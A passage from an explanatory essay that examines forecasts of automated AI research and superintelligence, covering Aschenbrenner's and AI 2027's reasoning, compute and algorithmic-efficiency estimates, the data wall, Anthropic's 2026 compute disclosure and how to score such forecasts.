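# Forecasts of automated AI research from compute scaling and post-training gains

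## What the forecasts claim and how the reasoning runs

A forecast of automated AI research predicts when AI systems will be able to do the work of the researchers and engineers who build them, and how fast AI will progress after that. Two of the best known are Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), a book-length essay, and *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, a scenario that describes the next few years in dated episodes. Both predict that superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, will follow soon after AI takes over AI research, perhaps within a year. The forecasters reason from the computing power used to train a model, the efficiency of the training methods, and the improvements developers make after the main training.

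### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In pretraining, developers run trillions of tokens of web pages, books and computer code through the network. After each batch, the training program compares the network's probabilities with the tokens that came next and adjusts every parameter slightly to make those tokens more probable. The loss is the average size of the error. A freshly pretrained model can continue any text, but it makes a poor assistant. It may well respond to a question with a list of further questions, because web pages often contain such lists.

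In post-training, developers show the model examples of good answers and adjust it towards the answers that human raters prefer. They also have it attempt mathematics and programming problems many times, and reinforce the correct attempts. Then they may connect it to tools such as a web browser, and to software that lets it carry out long tasks in many steps. Aschenbrenner calls most of this "unhobbling", because he thinks the pretrained model already has abilities it cannot yet use.

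Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 1.75×10^11 × 3×10^11, or roughly 3×10^23 FLOP, the figure Kokotajlo and colleagues use. For GPT-4 they use 2×10^25 FLOP, nearly 70 times as much. Forecasters usually express such ratios in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. The increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is about 1.8 OOMs.

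A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates the loss to the resources spent. In its simplest form it reads

L(C) = E + (C₀/C)^α

where C is training compute, E is the loss that no amount of compute can remove (text is partly unpredictable), and C₀ and α are constants that researchers estimate from the data. Take α = 0.05 as an illustration. Ten times the compute then multiplies the removable part of the loss by 10^−0.05, about 0.89, which is a cut of 11%. The next 11% costs another factor of ten. So progress along the curve is regular enough for a developer to predict a large run from small ones, and it is also very expensive. The formula covers the loss and nothing else. Which abilities a model has at a given loss is a separate and much looser inference.

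Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. If a better algorithm lets a run of 10^25 FLOP match what used to take 3×10^25, algorithmic efficiency has tripled, and forecasters credit the run with an effective compute of 3×10^25 FLOP. In orders of magnitude (OOMs), multiplying these becomes adding them, which is why Aschenbrenner calls the method "counting the OOMs". He estimates about half an OOM a year from compute and half from algorithms, plus further gains from unhobbling.

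### The chain of reasoning

The argument starts with companies buying more compute and their researchers finding better algorithms. Both increase effective compute. Models' abilities rise with it, as they have in the past, and post-training makes more of those abilities usable. At some point a model can do an AI researcher's job, which includes having ideas, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. A company can then run many copies of that model around the clock. Aschenbrenner imagined hundreds of millions of them compressing a decade of algorithmic progress into one year. Better algorithms make better automated researchers, which find still better algorithms, and this loop continues until it produces superintelligence. Superintelligence then takes over much of the world's other work, which changes the economy.

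Each step in the argument can fail even if the earlier ones hold. Investors may stop paying for larger training runs, or electricity may run short. Training loss may keep falling while models stay bad at long projects. AI may write all of a company's code and still choose its experiments poorly. A million automated researchers may spend most of their time waiting for chips to test their ideas on. New ideas may become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, so progress speeds up for a while and then slows well short of superintelligence. Even a superintelligence would have to work with factories, laws and customers that change no faster than before.

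The argument makes six claims: inputs grow, abilities improve as a result, AI can do AI research, research speeds up, superintelligence follows, and the economy changes. Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all six together a chance of 0.8^6, or about 26%. At 95% each, the result is about 74%, so two people who both think every claim is likely can still disagree widely about the conclusion.

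However, a sceptic can make any prediction look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps and multiplying their probabilities. Many of the failures listed above would also delay the outcome without preventing it, so a probability for the chain means little without a date. If compute grows at half the expected rate, for example, a forecast for 2028 may become one for the 2030s.

### Where the idea comes from

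The idea of this loop is much older than language models. The British mathematician Irving John Good described it as early as 1959. Once people have a good enough machine, Good (1959) wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, they can set it to designing a better one, and "at this point an 'explosion' will clearly occur". Good (1965) gave the famous version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* reproduces the passage.

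"Unquestionably" is too strong. Even if a machine can design a better one, the improvement may be small or the next round slow, and if each round brings a smaller gain for more effort, the process stalls. Good also thought that the designers would first have to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both. Good considered it "more probable than not" that such a machine would exist within the twentieth century. Boys Who Cried AI, a website that collects predictions of superintelligence, lists that prediction as closed and wrong.

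Good had no way to get from measurable inputs to a date. Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) supplied one. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors*, Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that funds work on AI safety, asked Cotra, a senior researcher there, to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. The report was posted with a warning that it did not yet reflect the foundation's institutional view. Cotra first used biology to estimate the training compute needed for a transformative AI, meaning one with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The estimates, called "anchors", ranged from the computation a human brain performs while growing up to all the computation that evolution went through to produce brains. Cotra then estimated when somebody could afford each amount, given cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets. Cotra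 spread probability over the anchors and, as the AI trends research group Epoch AI explains, reserved 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low.

Cotra's main forecast was a probability distribution centred on the 2050s. In a retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander credited the report with recognising the importance of scaling and foreseeing the AI boom, but judged that its central date "no longer seems plausible". Alexander is not a neutral judge, because he helped write a forecast with much earlier dates. Still, AI has advanced much faster since 2020 than a date in the 2050s would suggest.

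Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay also forecasts from compute, but without the biological comparisons. He argued that GPT-2 in 2019 had roughly the abilities of a preschooler and GPT-4 in 2023 those of a smart high-school student, and that the trends pointed to another jump of the same size in the four years after GPT-4. He concluded that it is "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models will do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, and wrote that this only requires "believing in straight lines on a graph". The forecast relies heavily on the comparison with schoolchildren, which Aschenbrenner himself called highly imperfect.

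*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, presents the forecast as a story about a fictional company, OpenBrain. It has two endings, one in which the developers slow down and one in which they race. The team wrote it period by period, discarded the first version and started again, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Alexander's summary in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) is that coding agents become good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially, AI passes the human level around the middle of that year, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028.

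### Who the forecasters are

Aschenbrenner was born in Germany, entered Columbia University at 15 and graduated top of the class at 19. He worked at the FTX Future Fund, a charity that collapsed along with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it, then in 2023 joined the OpenAI team charged with controlling AI smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, officially for leaking internal information. According to Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy…*, Aschenbrenner says that he had sent three outside researchers a brainstorming document on safety and security, that this was normal practice, and that the real reason for his firing was a memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient". OpenAI denies that his security concerns led to the dismissal.

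Around the time the essay appeared, Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund, also named Situational Awareness, to invest based on its argument. Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross and the founders of the payments company Stripe backed it. A spokesperson told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had almost all of his net worth in the fund and was engaged to Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive. By November 2026 the fund held an estimated $5 billion stake in Anthropic, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*.

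Aschenbrenner has his savings in the fund, so he loses money if he is wrong, and his friend Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, defends the fund on those grounds. But an investor who already owns AI shares also gains when other people come to believe the forecast, whether or not it is true. An AI governance expert who knew Aschenbrenner told Goldman that the essay was a big achievement, but that its ideas were already common wisdom inside the leading labs and Aschenbrenner had mainly packaged them well. This counts slightly in the forecast's favour, since it means the essay reports what many insiders believed, but it also means their agreement provides little independent confirmation.

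The fund's returns are a poor test of the forecast because their swings reflected leverage and timing. The fund lost 65% in the third quarter of 2026, after borrowed bets on AI stocks went wrong, but was still up 88.5% for the year through September, as Dina (2026) reported in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'*. These figures imply that an investor's stake was worth about 5.4 times its January value at the end of June. The case for automated research did not change nearly as much between June and September as the fund's value did.

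Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, is also a former OpenAI researcher. His reputation as a forecaster rests largely on a blog post he wrote in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, which anticipated models that reason step by step, $100 million training runs and American controls on chip exports. The post predicted the export controls for 2024, but they came in 2022, and the wave of AI propaganda it described did not materialise. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after the post. He broke with the company in mid-2024 and founded the AI Futures Project. His co-authors are Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting initiative; Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy; Romeo Dean, a Harvard student who specialises in AI hardware; and Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it readable. The project also has a financial link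 to the industry. *Introducing AI 2027* lists Jonas Vollmer as a member, and his venture firm invested early in Anthropic.

### What a checkable forecast states

A checkable forecast specifies an event that outsiders could recognise, a date, a probability and any condition on which it depends. If a forecaster says "by 2028, unless governments intervene" and governments do intervene, the forecast is void, and nobody should score it as wrong. The forecaster has to state the condition in advance, because an exception added afterwards is an excuse.

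| Forecast | Event | Date | Probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | A machine that far surpasses every human intellectually | Within the twentieth century | Above 50% | None |
| Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI | Every year, centred on the 2050s | A figure for each year | The biological anchors are a fair guide to the compute needed |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Models do the work of an AI researcher or engineer | By 2027 | "Strikingly plausible", no figure | The trends continue |
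| Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025 | AI research accelerates sharply and leads to superintelligence | 2027 to early 2028 | 2027 as the single most likely year | None for the date; two endings |

Good's forecast is the oldest of the four and the easiest to score. Aschenbrenner's "strikingly plausible" is the hardest, because the phrase fits a probability of 20% about as well as one of 70%, and either outcome would be consistent with it.

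He has since become more specific. In a letter to investors dated 24 November 2026, he predicted that Claude, Anthropic's model, would automate half of the company's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by November 2027, with full superintelligence in 2028. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported these milestones in *巨亏65%后，“AI股神”发167页信押注2028超级智能与万亿AI收入* and added that he described the curve behind the automation figures as an assumption, not a fit to data. The near dates are a strength of the forecast, but "half of research and development" could mean half the tasks, half the working hours or half the value, and these milestones may be years apart.

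Many readers took the title of *AI 2027* to mean that Kokotajlo and colleagues expected superhuman AI in 2027. In November 2025 they added a note to the page "to prevent misunderstandings", saying that 2027 had been their modal year at the time of publication and that their medians were somewhat later. The mode is the single most likely year, and the median is the year by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%. The two can be far apart.

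| Year of arrival | Chance of arrival in that period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 or earlier | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 19% | 27% |
| 2028 | 14% | 41% |
| 2029 | 11% | 52% |
| 2030 | 8% | 60% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 80% |
| Later or never | 20% | 100% |

The mode here is 2027 and the median is 2029. A forecaster with these beliefs can call 2027 the most likely year and still give a 73% chance that the event won't have happened by the end of it. The median is later than the mode because the event can arrive only a little before the most likely year, but it can arrive decades after it, or never. Timelines for new technology nearly always have this skewed shape.

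Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was still writing the scenario, and the other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s, as Alexander explained in *Introducing AI 2027* on the day the scenario came out. The team left the story in 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered that the single most likely year, and partly because moving it would have been inconvenient. Alexander suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means about a one in five chance that events move at least that quickly.

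The Brier score is one standard way to grade such a forecast once its date has passed. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. The forecaster in the table gave a 27% chance that the event would happen by the end of 2027. That forecast will score 0.07, which is good, if the event has not happened by then, and 0.53 if it has. The second score is worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would get either way.

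## Estimating growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency

Effective compute combines training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Outsiders can estimate training compute fairly directly from chip orders, power contracts and occasional disclosures. They have to infer algorithmic efficiency from model performance, and their estimates of it differ far more.

### Training compute and the clusters behind it

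The compute used in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each can do per second, the share of that speed achieved in practice, and the length of the run. For example, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations per second, would perform about 3×10^25 FLOP if they ran at 40% of full speed for 90 days. That is close to the usual estimates for GPT-4. Aschenbrenner likewise estimates that GPT-4 was trained on a cluster of linked chips equivalent to about 10,000 H100s.

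His figures for past models come from Epoch AI:

| Model | Training compute | Growth over the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 4×10^21 FLOP | |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3×10^23 FLOP | About 2 OOMs |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 8×10^24 to 4×10^25 FLOP | 1.5 to 2 OOMs |

This is nearly one OOM a year, but Aschenbrenner rightly based his forecast on the slower trend of the previous decade and a half, about 0.5 OOMs a year, or a little more than a tripling. The faster rate included a jump that a developer can make only once, when OpenAI went from a small experiment for GPT-2 to a whole data centre for GPT-3. For GPT-4 it needed a new and much larger cluster. He estimated that Moore's law, the steady improvement in chips, delivered only 1 to 1.5 OOMs per decade even in its heyday. Most of the growth in the longer trend came from bigger budgets, and some from chips designed for AI. Four years at 0.5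 OOMs a year make 2 OOMs, which he thought very likely by the end of 2027. He considered 3 plausible.

He then worked out what the largest training cluster would look like if the trend held:

| Year | Growth since GPT-4's cluster | H100 equivalents | Cost | Power | Comparable to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | 10,000 homes |
| 2024 | 1 OOM | 100,000 | Billions | 100 MW | 100,000 homes |
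| 2026 | 2 OOMs | 1 million | Tens of billions | 1 GW | The Hoover Dam |
| 2028 | 3 OOMs | 10 million | Hundreds of billions | 10 GW | A small or medium US state |
| 2030 | 4 OOMs | 100 million | Over $1 trillion | 100 GW | Over 20% of US electricity production |

Between 2022 and 2030, the compute in this table grows 10,000-fold and its cost about 2,000-fold, so cheaper computing accounts for only a factor of five. If budgets stopped growing, compute would grow only fivefold over the eight years, or about 0.1 OOMs a year. The trend therefore depends on investors continuing to multiply their spending. Aschenbrenner expected them to, because revenue was rising quickly. According to press reports, OpenAI's annualised revenue had doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion in the six months to February 2024. Extending that doubling, he projected that a large technology company would be earning $100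 billion a year from AI by mid-2026.

Training clusters are only part of the spending, since companies also need chips to serve their customers. Aschenbrenner's rough projection for all AI investment rises from $150 billion in 2024 to $500 billion in 2026, $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030, which is more than a quarter of US GDP in 2024. AI chips would need all of the 2024 advanced production capacity of TSMC, the main manufacturer, by 2028 and four times that capacity by 2030. AI would also consume as much power in 2030 as the United States generated in 2024. He reported that developers already found electricity harder to get than money, because sites, permits and power connections take longer to arrange than chip deliveries.

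The compute levels in the rows up to 2026 require a few very large construction projects, while the 2030 level requires a reorganisation of the economy. A forecast of automated research in 2027 or 2028 therefore depends fairly little on the compute trend continuing, but a forecast for the mid-2030s can't assume growth of 0.5 OOMs a year until then. Anyone who believes that compute drives progress should put extra probability on the next few years and less on the decade after.

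### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

The standard method holds performance fixed and asks how much less compute a later model needs to reach it.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that by 2019 developers could match AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012, with 44 times less compute. That is a little over 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. They warned that this figure might be far too low as a measure of all algorithmic progress, because the method only covers things an older model could already do. For an ability that first appeared in 2019, the 2012 methods might have needed an astronomical amount of compute, so a ratio of the two amounts would mean little.

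Later researchers fitted statistical models to large collections of published results. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated that the compute needed for a given accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, halved every nine months (95% confidence interval 4 to 25 months). They judged that better algorithms had been about as important as more compute.

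Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did the same for text. They started from a scaling law that separates the number of parameters N from the number of training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

They then replaced the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D) with "effective" values that grow exponentially with the year of publication, so a later model with the same N and D has a lower predicted loss. The growth rate of these values measures algorithmic progress. Since compute is roughly 6ND, the two growth rates add up. If the parameters and tokens needed for a given loss each halve every 16 months, the compute needed halves every 8 months. They tried around 90 versions of this statistical model, chose the one that best predicted held-out results, and fitted it to about 230 language models published from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that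 the compute needed halved about every 8 months, with an interval of 5 to 14 months. Over the same period, growth in compute contributed more to performance than better algorithms did.

Aschenbrenner rounded both results to 0.5 OOMs a year and projected 1 to 3 OOMs of efficiency gains between GPT-4 and the end of 2027, with 2 as the best guess. He also noted that the cost of getting about half the problems right on MATH, a set of high-school competition questions, had fallen nearly 1,000-fold in under two years. But he acknowledged that this is the cost of running a model, which developers can cut without making training more efficient.

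The most useful recent estimate is by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. A single benchmark is a poor ruler for long periods, because early models all score near zero on it and later ones near 100%. They combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, giving each model m a capability C_m and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b, so that

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

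where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and α_b sets how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same method on a different scale.

To estimate efficiency from capability, they expressed a model's capability as C_m = k ln F_m + b_m, where F_m is training compute, k is the increase in capability per unit increase in ln F_m, and b_m is the quality of the model's algorithms. It is hard to separate k from b because newer models usually have both more compute and better algorithms. They therefore estimated k by comparing models of different sizes within the same family, which share a training recipe and differ only in compute. Meta's three LLaMA families gave an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by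 a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

The estimated gain in algorithmic efficiency depends on k, which the researchers had to estimate from only three model families. LLaMA 2 alone implies a fourfold gain per year and LLaMA 3.1 a twentyfold gain, and the researchers could not explain the difference. Their full range is 1-fold to 50-fold per year. When they tracked the models with the best algorithms at each date instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rose to ninefold.

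| Study | Measure of performance | Gain per year | OOMs per year | Range in OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | 0.2 | None given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition, 2012–2021 | 2.5× | 0.4 | 0.1–0.9 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 0.45 | 0.3–0.7 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 38 benchmarks combined | 6× | 0.8 | 0–1.7 |

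Benchmark scores also reflect improvements made after pretraining, which the text-prediction study leaves out, so the sixfold figure does not prove that progress has sped up since 2023. A forecaster who uses 0.8 OOMs a year and then adds a separate allowance for post-training counts some gains twice. Over four years, a rate of 0.8 OOMs a year gives about a 1,600-fold gain, compared with 60-fold at 0.45.

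### The training runs of 2026

Developers usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, so for several years outsiders had to guess it. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic published some of its figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, reported that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP. He added that public estimates had typically been too high and that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, made the same points on X and said that some models were well below the figure, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The total includes post-training, according to a LessWrong discussion that cites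 a clarification by McCandlish (backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026).

OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 in 2022 with about 2×10^25 FLOP. At the trend rate of 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, a 2026 run would use about 2×10^27 FLOP, at least 20 times what most Claude models used. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites a faster rate, Epoch AI's 2024 estimate that the compute used to train notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. That rate would put a 2026 run above 5×10^27 FLOP.

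But "most" leaves room for larger models. Vladimir Nesov, who writes detailed compute estimates on LessWrong, replied to backslashN that Anthropic could still have used more compute for Mythos and Fable, its strongest models. Nesov's working estimate for Fable 5.0 is 3×10^26 FLOP. If that is right, the largest run grew about 15-fold from GPT-4, or roughly a third of an OOM a year, which is slower than Aschenbrenner's trend. Nesov expects the pretraining run that Anthropic has postponed to January 2027 to use about 1.5×10^27 FLOP, which would nearly reach the 2 OOMs of growth Aschenbrenner predicted for the end of 2027. These are one well-informed commenter's guesses, and Nesov had to lower several earlier ones after the disclosure.

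Anthropic's figure also doesn't cover its rivals. McCandlish said the company can't see other developers' numbers but believes it trains more efficiently than they do. He used the disclosure to argue that regulators should lower their compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, and conceded that this might affect Anthropic more than most other developers. The figure is a little more credible because the company is arguing for rules that would bind it, but Anthropic also has an obvious interest in being known for the best algorithms.

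If outsiders have overestimated compute, they have probably underestimated algorithmic efficiency. Suppose their compute estimate is right for a 2024 model but four times too high for its 2026 successor. They will then credit compute with a factor of four over two years, or two a year, that belongs to the algorithms. If they estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, the true rate is twelvefold. Kaplan's statement is a reason to favour the upper half of the range in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, at least for Anthropic. It also suggests that Aschenbrenner attributed too much growth to compute and too little to algorithms, although these errors partly cancel in the total.

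Even a correct count of operations is an imperfect measure of resources, because the number of operations a chip can do depends on the number format. The same chip can do at least twice as many operations in the same time in the 8-bit format FP8 as in the 16-bit format BF16. Nesov's revision was based partly on the conclusion that Anthropic had probably used BF16.

Final training runs also use only a small and changing share of a company's compute. On a cluster of a million H100 equivalents, the size Aschenbrenner projected for 2026, a run of 10^26 FLOP at 40% of full speed would take about three days. A developer with such a cluster can spend the rest of the year on experiments, failed runs, reinforcement learning and serving customers. Aschenbrenner noted that in 2024 Meta had 350,000 H100s but used only about 45,000 in its largest training clusters. Total compute could therefore have followed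 the trend while individual runs fell behind it. Research depends on total compute because researchers need chips to test their ideas, and *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) treats research compute as a separate input. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how a developer divides its compute. Regular figures of this kind from several companies would improve these forecasts more than further refining the statistics.

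Distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, can also distort efficiency estimates, because the smaller model's FLOP count normally leaves out the larger model's compute. Ho and colleagues' *Rosetta Stone* paper excludes distilled models from its efficiency estimate for this reason. Nesov suspects that Anthropic distilled Claude Opus 4.8 from a Mythos model, so some of the efficiency that Anthropic reports may come from compute that was not counted.

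### Efficiency gains that appear only at scale

Gundlach and colleagues give the best evidence that compute and algorithms are not separate inputs that a forecaster can add together, although the arithmetic so far has treated them that way.

Researchers tried to find the innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that the 2024 study of language models implies for 2012 to 2023. They took a small transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, and replaced its modern components with older ones to measure how much more compute it needed. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch to transformers, gave a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, the leading design before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a 21.7-fold gain. Even with generous allowances from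 the literature for better data and other untested changes, the total gain was below 100-fold.

Then they trained LSTMs and transformers at a series of sizes. The transformer's loss fell faster as compute grew, so its efficiency advantage grew from about 8-fold at a high loss to 29-fold at a lower one. At 2023 compute budgets, the extrapolated gain from switching from LSTMs to early transformers is 352-fold. The "Chinchilla" rule, under which developers enlarge the model and its training text in equal proportion, multiplies that gain by 3.7, and everything else multiplies it by 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, within a factor of seven of the figure they set out to explain. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

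Measured efficiency can therefore rise for years without anyone inventing anything. A company could train the same design every year, a transformer with a mixture of experts (a network that uses only some of its parts for each token), and increase only the compute. The design's efficiency would grow by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but it would not grow relative to an ordinary transformer, because it is always twice as efficient as one. A growth rate for algorithmic efficiency is incomplete unless the older method used for comparison is also given.

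The experiments used very small models, with at most 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation. When the researchers varied the gap between the two scaling exponents by 25% either way, the two innovations still accounted for most of the gain, though the multiples could be sensitive to the LSTM's exponent. The study stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning and most work on data, so it describes progress in the last decade better than progress in this one.

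Forecasts could be wrong if algorithmic progress slows when growth in compute does. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with two formulas. The usual assumption is that capability C = A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, so doubling A always doubles C. In the extreme alternative, C = min(A, T) × T. With T at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A from 10 to 1,000 has no effect until T grows as well. The paper also offers another explanation for the evidence. Researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they expected compute to keep growing, in which case they would look for different ones if it stopped.

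Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the effect but argues that it barely distorts the figures companies use internally. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3×10^25 in 2026. With the 2025 algorithms it would have needed 10^26 to match the new model, so it reports a gain of about 3.3-fold. A fair comparison would hold scale constant by running the 2026 algorithms on only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms need 2.5×10^25 to match that result, the gain is 2.5-fold, which is smaller but of the same order. The distortion is large in the study by Gundlach and colleagues because they compare designs across a decade in which compute grew enormously, but it is small for a company that compares its algorithms with last year's. Nobody outside the companies can check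 this, and Davidson asks the companies to publish the figures.

Anthropic's disclosure somewhat supports Davidson. If new algorithms only helped in much larger runs, a company that kept most of its runs under 10^26 FLOP should have progressed slowly, and Anthropic did not. But 10^26 FLOP is about 8,000 times the 2023 budget in the MIT study, so Anthropic's runs may already have been large enough for algorithms that need scale. The evidence doesn't show how quickly a developer with far less compute would progress.

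### Running out of text

Developers who follow the Chinchilla rule need ten times as much text for every hundredfold increase in compute. Aschenbrenner noted that Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, and that Common Crawl, the largest public archive of web pages, contains about 30 trillion after duplicates are removed. Ten times Llama 3's text is 150 trillion tokens, or five passes through that archive. Models learn less from each repetition and almost nothing after about 16 passes, so repetition could cover 2 more orders of magnitude of compute with some loss of efficiency, but not 4, which would take 50 passes. Aschenbrenner called this limit the data wall and acknowledged that progress would level off without something new.

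The leading models may already have reached this point. Nesov guesses that the Claude Opus 4 models have about 450 billion active parameters (the ones a model uses for each token) and that Anthropic trained them on 60 tokens per active parameter. That would mean 27 trillion tokens, close to the size of the whole deduplicated archive, and about 7×10^25 FLOP, which fits Anthropic's figure.

Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, an article for the legal and security site Lawfare, rejected Aschenbrenner's answer to the data wall, the shortage of new text for training. Aschenbrenner had written that insiders were optimistic, that laboratories were working on the problem and that deep learning had broken through earlier walls, which Kannegieter called faith. Analysts expected high-quality public text to run out around 2028, publishers' copyright lawsuits might remove some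 of it sooner, and AI-written pages were contaminating the rest. Much expertise also exists only in people's heads, which matters for a forecast about AI doing research. Kannegieter also asked how a developer could know that synthetic data, text that models generate for training, resembled the real world without real data to compare it with.

Kannegieter's critique listed data among several "leaps of faith". The others were the assumptions that GPT-4 matched a bright high-school student, that models can reason, and that researchers would stop them from inventing facts. The objection to the student comparison still holds, because a model can write better verse than a teenager and fail at tasks the teenager finds easy. Later models have weakened the claim that language models can't reason. Kannegieter based it on their failures at five-digit arithmetic and at ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles.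 The critique appeared about six weeks before OpenAI released o1, the first widely used model trained to reason at length before answering. In the *Rosetta Stone* data, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 is a reasoning model.

The same models are the best evidence against the concern about data. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training material by attempting problems. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the results, which addresses Kannegieter's question about how to know whether generated data is any good. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came entirely from post-training. A shortage of web text therefore can't have been decisive over that period.

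Developers have also got more out of the text they have. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared the gains from model design between GPT-2 and OLMo 2, a recent open model, with the gains from open training data between 2019 and 2025. The early data set was about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Later ones draw on the whole web and use trained classifiers to select the pages that most improve a model. Better data explained more of the gain, although Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that model design hardly mattered. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress may be better data. If so, forecasters should consider the data wall and algorithmic efficiency together, because better selection postpones the wall and becomes harder to repeat once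 developers have picked out the best pages.

The reply from reinforcement learning is weakest where answers are hard to check. Kannegieter pointed out that a game of Go ends in a clear win or loss, while most real work does not. Today the objection is often that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which would take years or decades to collect. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that such shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it. AI research is a mixed case, because a program can measure within minutes whether new code runs faster, but a research team may need months of expensive experiments to learn whether an idea was worth pursuing.

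## Estimating gains made after training, called unhobbling

Effective compute describes the base model that pretraining produces. Aschenbrenner counted unhobbling, the changes that let a model use abilities it already has, as a separate source of progress. He compared early language models to a person who must answer a hard maths problem with the first thing that comes to mind. The person may be able to solve it, but needs a scratchpad and some time.

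Unhobbling makes a given base model more useful, whereas an efficiency gain reduces the compute needed to train that model. The distinction is blurry because some post-training also teaches a model new things. Aschenbrenner considered unhobbling the hardest kind of progress to quantify and guessed that its gains were roughly as large as those from compute or from algorithms.

### The gains on Aschenbrenner's list

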